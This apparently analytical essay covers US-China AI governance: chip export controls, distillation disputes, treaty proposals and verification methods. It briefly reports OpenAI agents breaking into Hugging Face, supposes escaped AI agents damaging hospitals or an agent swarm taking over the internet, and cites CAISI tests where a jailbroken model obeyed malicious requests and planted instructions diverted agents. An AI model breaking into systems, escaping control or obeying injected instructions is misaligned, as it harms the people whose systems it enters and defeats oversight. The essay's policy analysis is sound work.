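Sharing a safety method is pointless if nobody on the other side would use it. The best evidence that someone in China would comes from research institutes. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for dangers that developers should not accept. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and Western models against it. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. These results are more convincing than a general promise because they are specific enough for outsiders to criticise.

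Company practice varies much more. Bucknall and colleagues mention voluntary safety commitments from late 2024, first signed by 17 Chinese companies. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also joined the international commitments developers made in Seoul that year. Yet half of the ten leading developers published no safety results with their releases over the past year, and published results may cover little beyond offensive content.

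In September 2025, CAISI published tests of DeepSeek's safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI belongs to a government that wants the world to buy American AI, and it chose the comparison. But DeepSeek's own account, published in *Nature* the same month, supports part of the criticism. The company rated the safety of its original R1 model as moderate and acknowledged that anyone could retrain a public model in ways that weaken its protections.

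These figures are more than a year old, a long time in this field, and they measure only some of what matters. A model that often complies with harmful requests but has little knowledge of pathogens may be less dangerous than a knowledgeable one that usually refuses. Stronger refusals would also help less with Chinese models than with American ones, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and users can remove the safeguards.

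China's government has done more to plan for AI risks than to test for them. In February 2025 the national emergency plan named AI safety as a risk to monitor, and an amended cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI, collected quotations in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including Xi's call in July to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi would be unlikely to say this if the idea were unwelcome in the Party. But no Chinese authority is known to have held back a model because it failed a test for loss of control.

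Chinese experts and parts of the government appear to take the risks seriously, but some large developers have yet to show that they do, so exchanges would be more useful if they reached the companies. The Shanghai laboratory already knows how to run the tests, and teaching it would achieve less than finding out what would persuade DeepSeek or Alibaba to publish their own tests. China could also help the US. Xiao notes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

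### Safety in parallel, and when it falls short

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" fits these conditions fairly well. Each government works on safety for its own reasons, and talks help both do it better. He insists that the talks stay free of bargaining. If Chinese officials offer safety measures only in return for access to chips, he would walk away, because he thinks people who treat safety as a concession will do it badly.

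The approach should work best for risks that first hurt the country that fails to control them. China has a strong reason to stop terrorists from using a Chinese model to make a pathogen, whatever the United States does. The incentive is weaker if the victims are mostly abroad. An AI agent that escaped from a Californian laboratory and damaged hospitals in Chengdu would do little direct harm to Americans, so an American government thinking only of its own citizens would spend too little on preventing it.

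Parallel action is also harder to sustain when a country could lose its lead by being cautious. For example, an American laboratory might be two months ahead of a Chinese one, with both about to release models that need three more months of testing. Both governments might prefer that both laboratories wait, but if only the American one waits, it ends up a month behind. Better information does not solve this. If Washington learned that the Chinese laboratory planned to test for three months, it might feel safe enough to have the American laboratory wait too, or it might let that laboratory release early and extend its lead to five months. To wait with any confidence, each government would need a promise from the other and some way to check it.

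Talks can also strengthen the argument for racing. If one delegation asks about tests for loss of control and the other seems unfamiliar with them, the first will go home with its worst suspicions confirmed.

Sheehan says the two countries will have to adapt quickly if safety in parallel proves insufficient. They negotiated the Lima sentence slowly even though it required no testing, which suggests they may struggle to do so.

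## Chip controls and the dispute over copied models

A laboratory with a comfortable lead can take three more months for testing, and Washington tries to keep American laboratories ahead of Chinese ones mainly by controlling chips. Frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power, and two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the best AI chips. The United States uses export controls, which are government limits on selling or providing technology abroad, to restrict how many of these chips Chinese developers can use. Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and the two governments may not be able to discuss AI safety without also discussing that dispute.

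### What China can buy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the terms for selling chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

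Since January 2026 BIS has decided case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Before that, it presumed it would refuse them. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, just qualifies. BIS still presumes it will refuse more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line.

An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers. The US government also takes a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra (2026), a legal publication. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips have to come to the United States first for testing and the fee. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will refuse a license if the same chips go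 to China directly from a third country.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than the licences allow. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures cited in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Yet *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July a Commerce official told Congress only a "very small quantity" had arrived. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

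Nearly a third of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) adds that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. Critics also object to who received the chips, so the small number of deliveries doesn't settle their complaint.

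### Four years of reversals

US policy on chip exports to China has changed direction often since 2022. The table is based mainly on Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* and on law firms' summaries of the rules.

| Date | What Washington did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
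| October 2023 | Closed the gap through which Nvidia sold chips designed to fall just below the limits | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and blacklisted 140 more organisations | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China | Tighter |
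| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| Summer 2025 | Allowed the H20 again in return for a share of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended that extension for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | Agreed to licensed sales of the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

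Changes in technology explain some of the early steps but few of the later ones. The November 2025 suspension of the Affiliates Rule came "in the wake of" trade negotiations with China (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). American officials had insisted before the Geneva talks that technology controls were not negotiable, but eighteen months later Beijing had good reason to think they could be negotiated.

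### Renting chips in Malaysia

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips legally and sold computing time on them over the internet. The rule BIS released on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia that rents 500 of its H200s to a Chinese developer would be under the limit. If the developer later wanted 800, the data centre would need permission, even if it had installed the chips years earlier.

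Data centres that share work count as one, but ten unconnected ones could apparently each rent out 700 chips to the same developer. The developer would struggle to train a single large model on such scattered chips, but could use them to run a finished model for customers.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the other main terms. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date of 19 November to obtain a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027. Computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as suggesting products to shoppers, is exempt. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company that meets reporting requirements.

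The licences for the five countries are meant to curb smuggling. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The timing of the rule was also partly due to a domestic scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

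The rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that selling computing time was outside its export rules, since the seller ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to let it regulate such sales. It now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with amusement.

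### What the distillation accusations rest on

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips by distilling American models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the leading American laboratories forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

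OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the charge to Congress in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic published the most detailed accusation, saying that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. The State Department then told its embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models.

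Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from other firms. It did not publish the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it presented the findings as a further argument for chip controls.

When DeepSeek released R1 in 2025, it reported that it had made small open models much better at reasoning with only 800,000 examples. By that standard, the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax could teach a model a great deal. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek look less important, though a developer could still use them to improve particular skills. Nobody has shown publicly how much of any Chinese model's ability came from American models' answers.

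The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations groundless and an attack on China's progress in AI. DeepSeek had given its most specific reply earlier, with its September 2025 paper in *Nature*. The company denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers but acknowledged that its training data came from the web, which contains a lot of text written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later claims about fraudulent accounts. Sympathisers also reply that American laboratories trained their own models on books and websites without asking permission. That is a fair point about hypocrisy, but it has no bearing on whether the accusations are true.

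The main safety worry is that a copied model may acquire the original's skills without its refusals. If a developer trains a model only on the original's answers about programming, the model gets better at programming but doesn't learn when to decline a request to write code for an attack.

### The order on Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government applied export controls to a finished model. Anthropic had announced in April that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It shared Mythos with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against dangerous cyber and biology requests.

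Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew Fable for all users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A public service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals, so withdrawal may have been the only quick way to comply. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

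The order affected allies as much as China. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the order revealed a "kill switch" for American models, which will make it harder to persuade other countries to give up Chinese ones. He writes that officials in Beijing have similarly told users to uninstall Anthropic's models and are moving towards restricting China's most capable models to approved users. Both governments fear that the other will attack them with their own best models.

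### How far ahead is the United States?

Public estimates put the American lead in models at several months. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares models using an index that combines many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. CAISI, the American testing center, has compared individual Chinese models with American ones.

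| Estimate | Size of the gap | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese against American models, January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Models that laboratories have not released |
| Epoch AI, open against closed models, October 2025 | About 3 months | Which country the models come from |
| British institute, open against closed models, December 2025 | 4 to 8 months | Which country the models come from |
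| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months | Other Chinese developers, some of which may be ahead of DeepSeek |

All four estimates are more than six months old. They also don't measure how many people each country's data centres can serve, which a chip shortage might affect most. Developers can tune their models for well-known tests, so public scores may overstate any model's ability. CAISI used some unpublished tests to avoid this, but it is part of the US government, which is competing with China.

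A lag in months is also hard to translate into danger. The same lag means a bigger gap in ability when progress is faster. The British institute measures a model's cyber ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can finish. In late 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, and in 2026 it shortened the estimate to under five. A model eight months behind could manage tasks half as long as the leader's at the slower pace, but only a third as long with a doubling every five months. The institute's test networks mostly lack people defending them, so these figures don't show how either country's models would fare against a well-guarded target.

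The US lead in chips is probably longer. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. If he is right, Chinese developers have done well despite the gap. Efficient engineering, rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation could all have contributed, but public evidence does not show how much each did.

### The case for staying ahead

Those who want the United States to keep its lead over China argue that the lead gives American laboratories time to be cautious. If a laboratory is eight months ahead and finds a worrying fault, it can take three months to fix it and still be five months ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that withholding chips from China gives democracies extra time to build AI more carefully.

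The second argument is that a lead in AI gives Washington leverage. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants Washington to tighten export controls to keep the largest possible lead. He also hopes for safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's own. A government has more to gain from a deal while it is behind and short of chips, and can refuse one once it has caught up.

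Bessent adds a third argument, that the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. For example, the roughly 150 organisations in 15 countries with early access to Mythos could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. If an equivalent Chinese model took eight months to appear, defenders would have that long to prepare.

This last argument seems the strongest to me on the evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone slowing down.

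An American laboratory that pauses has to worry about other American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. An eight-month national lead over China does little to reassure a company whose nearest American competitor is only a few weeks behind. Trump has also treated the national lead as a reason to avoid guardrails.

### Containment, and a chip industry of China's own

Chinese officials say the United States uses security as an excuse to suppress a competitor. After the November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security and called the restrictions economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University calls the policy "technological containment"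 and attributes the hurried rule to political pressure and rivalry between American departments.

Chen's point about rivalry has some support. BIS itself announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and Bessent had complained publicly about delays at the Commerce Department.

The broader charge is partly right too. American officials openly want to keep China behind in AI, and McGuire would use safety agreements to constrain its development. No Chinese organisation had early access to Mythos, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for it. From Beijing, it can look as if America shares safety only with its friends and merely restricts China. But Washington mostly defends the chip controls on military grounds, without claiming that they prevent AI accidents. The two claims are easy to confuse in Chinese, because *anquan* can mean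 either safety or security. Washington also approved 879,000 chips, which it would not have done under a policy of pure containment.

Many American critics of the controls also object that they push China to build its own chips. This would destroy the leverage the controls are supposed to provide, because a threat to withhold American chips works only if China wants to buy them. Beijing now requires import licences for the H200 and has held purchases down to reduce its dependence on American technology. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that domestic chips were already taking over the market.

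China was trying to make its own chips well before 2022, however, and it limited imports of the H200 after Washington loosened the rules. So selling more chips might not have changed its plans much. The applications for 3.4 million chips in six months suggest that Chinese companies want American hardware more than their government wants them to have it. That demand gives Washington some leverage, which will shrink as Chinese chips improve.

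### Can safety talks leave chips out?

Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander all want chips kept out of the safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander also think American negotiators should not use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do or to press China to give up open models. Even McGuire, who wants tighter controls, thinks the talks should cover only safety.

There is a good practical reason not to offer Beijing chips in exchange for testing its models for biological risks. The offer would give it an incentive to hold back the tests until it received the chips.

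The opposing argument is that Washington is asking a rival to accept limits while working to keep that rival behind. This difficulty was clear in Geneva, where Chinese delegates kept returning to export controls. In November the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the new curbs went ahead, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the AI dialogue.

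Later events give some support to each side. Trump and Xi met three days after BIS released the rule, and according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of more cooperation on AI. The account did not mention chips. Beijing evidently put its relationship with Trump ahead of an immediate quarrel. But no public record shows that the November round of the AI dialogue took place, and if it did not, nobody outside the two governments knows whether the chip rule was the reason.

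The two subjects are also hard to separate because the same people handle both. Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue and runs the department that helped write the chip rule. He also leads the trade talks, where the two governments have already bargained over controls. A Chinese negotiator who agrees to leave chips off the AI agenda can still raise them with Bessent in the trade talks.

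How much this matters depends on what Washington wants from the talks. China loses nothing by learning that an escaped American AI agent is in its hospitals' computer systems, so it has reason to accept warnings whatever happens with chip controls. It can also gain from comparing tests on the same terms.

Limits on the models themselves are harder, although not all of them would favour the United States. If both governments agreed to build nothing more capable than today's best American model, American laboratories would have to stop at once, while Chinese ones could continue for perhaps eight months until they caught up. Beijing might accept that even with the chip controls in place, if it believed the Americans had stopped. Washington would be more reluctant. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would hurt China more, because so many of its leading models are open. If Washington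 asked for such a ban while refusing to sell Blackwell chips, Beijing would almost certainly ask for the chips in return.

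## Proposals for binding limits and how they could be checked

If both governments agreed to limit AI development, each would suspect the other of secretly exceeding the limit. Proposals for such agreements all rely on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, unlike ideas for better algorithms. The chips are expensive, come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity, which is why the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification.

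### A ban on large training runs

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Scher and colleagues think such a system could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make one safe, so the ban might have to last for decades.

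Their draft measures each training run by the total number of calculations it takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the run;
- above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.

The upper limit is low enough to ban developers from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

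Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower speed, 16 chips would need a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the threshold for the ban, so a small hidden cluster could not do much.

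Better algorithms would gradually weaken a limit on training computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips in a basement could train it in a week. Their draft therefore also bans some research into better algorithms, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and for whistleblowers to report the rest.

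The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that runs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Each power would also use its own intelligence services. States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. If a government tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, wording broad enough to include sabotage or an air strike.

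Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that neither government wants such an agreement today. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a more permissive plan in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to *AI 2040*, explains how the deal would work.

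1. Both countries send auditors to the companies that design and make AI chips, so that new chips go only to licensed customers.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, and find an estimated 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can install monitoring equipment and check what the other is doing.

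Companies would keep training models under a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. Kimmel says the plan includes declarations of computing power and a training pause by 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's account, training speeds up in the early 2030s and the long pause comes in the mid-2030s, once models match the most brilliant humans. Researchers would then spend about ten years using those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

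Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth, but would have little say over the rules. If either the US or China broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's AI data centres, but would then lose its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying data centres. In the plan's own example, a Chinese company discovers a way for models to keep learning while they work, American experts think it too dangerous, and the two presidents shout at each other until Xi gives in.

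According to the same essay, the comparison with nuclear deterrence also has a weak point. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one, but experts often disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous. A co-author of the plan replied that a deal with open research and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present situation, even if governments had to improvise the rest.

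The two proposals also differ on how much cheating an agreement can survive. If China had a million H100s and hid the 1.5 percent that Plan A's inspectors would miss, those 15,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. The AI Futures Project accepts this because it calculates that a hidden project of the expected size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that calculation is wrong, Plan A fails even if its inspectors find as many chips as they hope to.

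Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes another danger of a long pause. Chips and banned software techniques would accumulate during the pause, and a government that broke the deal could use them all at once. That government might have superintelligence within a week, and fear of this would tempt its rival to act first. MIRI's research ban would reduce the danger by limiting the discovery of new techniques that could be stockpiled, but it would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

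Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who wrote Plan A individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Even if the two governments signed the deal, they see about a 48 percent chance that it would fail or lose much of its force in its first decade.

### What people inside the companies ask for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one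 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He asks for three things from governments:

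- to require every frontier company to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, as Anthropic has promised to do;
- to help companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which they cannot legally agree on by themselves;
- to seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei would keep chip controls throughout. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against theft and distillation, so that China does not overtake the United States during a slowdown. He proposes no penalty for a country that refuses to coordinate, but the chip controls would in effect already penalize China, since it would stay short of chips whether or not it agreed.

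In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He still considers a halt to AI development neither possible nor desirable. His proposals are much closer to what a government could do next year than MIRI's treaty or Plan A, but most of them would bind only American companies.

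Neither government welcomed the September essay. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times in Beijing called the idea an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei's position on chips makes the Chinese accusation easy to understand, because he wants China to remain behind during any agreement.

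### When racing is the best choice

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory. The model also fits the two governments, each of which can race ahead or hold back. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China. All the numbers are invented.

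**If racing carries no risk of catastrophe**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each would break it even if certain that the other would keep it.

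Now suppose that if either country races, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 20. This reduces both countries' average payoffs by 2 in every cell except the one where both hold back.

**If racing carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

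If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, scoring 3 instead of 2. If China races, the United States should still race, because by holding back alone it would lose the competition without preventing the catastrophe. Both countries holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

The first table turns into the second when leaders believe the risk is above 5 percent. Racing against a restrained rival gains one extra point, and a 5 percent chance of losing 20 cancels that gain exactly. If an American president thought the risk was 10 percent and Xi thought it was 2 percent, Xi would value racing against a restrained America at 3.6 and holding back at 3. China would race, and the Americans would have to race too. A deal can hold only if both leaders take the danger seriously. Chinese delegates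 in Geneva reportedly found runaway AI too academic, and that view makes a lasting deal harder to reach.

Experts disagree about the risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

Even leaders who accept the second table need some confidence in each other. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, holding back is the better choice for the United States only if it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If the risk is 20 percent, that threshold falls to 25 percent. Inspections can raise each side's confidence in the other, and greater fear of a catastrophe lowers the confidence required.

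Trump's remark about winning fits the first table. The companies' position fits either table, because in both, joint restraint is better than a joint race and holding back alone is the worst result. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, Anthropic called for a verifiable way to pace development together and OpenAI's chief scientist wanted to coordinate a slowdown, but neither company adopted a formal pause.

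Real countries are less symmetrical than these. If American leaders valued their lead more, so that racing against a restrained China was worth 6 to them instead of 4, they would still race at a 10 percent risk, while China would prefer a deal. Friedman is thinking of this kind of difficulty when he accuses Plan A of confusing a shared interest with a bargain that both sides have reason to keep. One of the plan's authors partly agrees, saying that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want an agreement. But *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China, which leads in many other industries, expects to fall further behind. Kimmel adds that China is building up its nuclear forces towards parity before it negotiates limits on them, and may do the same with AI.

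The risk may also grow when a second country joins the race. If that adds more than five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the United States should hold back even while China races. Few people in Washington seem to believe this.

### When cheating does not pay

Suppose that a government has signed an agreement and is thinking about a secret training run. It gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is p, the average result of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. This is below zero when G is smaller than p(G + L), so the agreement deters cheating when

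p > G / (G + L).

If a government gained 10 from an undetected violation and lost 40 from a detected one (both invented values), the threshold for deterrence would be a detection probability of 10/50, or 20 percent. Inspectors who caught one violation in five could just about deter that government.

This suggests that imperfect inspections could deter cheating, but the result depends heavily on how much a government expects to gain. If a secret project promised lasting military dominance, a leader might value it at 360. With the same loss of 40, the chance of detection needed to deter the project would rise to 90 percent. A modest chance of detection is therefore less useful against a government that expects to benefit greatly from superintelligence.

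The formula leaves out several other things:

- **Timing.** If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of noticing a project in any month, they have a 46 percent chance of catching one that takes a year, but only 5 percent for one that takes a month. And a government that completes its project before anyone notices may no longer fear punishment.
- **Willingness to punish.** L is the loss the cheater expects, and it shrinks if the other side depends on trade with the cheater or finds the evidence embarrassing.
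- **Secret methods.** An intelligence agency may be very good at finding hidden data centres, but this deters nobody who does not know about it.
- **False alarms.** If inspectors check 500 honest data centres and wrongly suspect 1 percent of them, they make five false accusations in every round. Governments that stop believing accusations also stop acting on true ones.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

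*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by what they require of the inspected country. A government can use some on its own, while others need access to the rival's sites or special hardware. Intrusive methods usually reveal more, but countries have more reason to refuse them.

**Chip registers.** A register would record each advanced chip from the factory to its current owner. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Chips already sold are harder to track because some owners will not come forward and neither government would believe the other's list. American prosecutors have alleged a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, which suggests that a register could miss many chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would confirm their location remotely. Scher and colleagues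 consider such technology immature and worry that owners could get around it, for example by not installing updates.

**Data-centre inspections.** Inspections could begin now if governments allowed them. Inspectors would compare the chips in the building with the register, check serial numbers and measure the site's power use. But a visit reveals little about how the chips were used before it, and inspectors cannot visit a site they don't know about. They might also see things the host wants to keep secret, such as the layout of a data centre that its armed forces also use.

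**Workload declarations.** A developer declares what its chips are doing, for example answering customers' questions with an approved model. A device on the network cables records data that passes between the chips. Inspectors then check some of the developer's claims by repeating randomly chosen pieces of work on computers that both sides trust and seeing whether the results match. If 1 percent of the work was not what the developer declared, just 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, provided the device recorded everything.

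This method could help a treaty the most, but it is the least ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose equipment and build a data centre that both sides had checked, to run the comparison without exposing private data. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of a similar system on a single rack of H200s, which is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has a commercial interest in being optimistic about verification.

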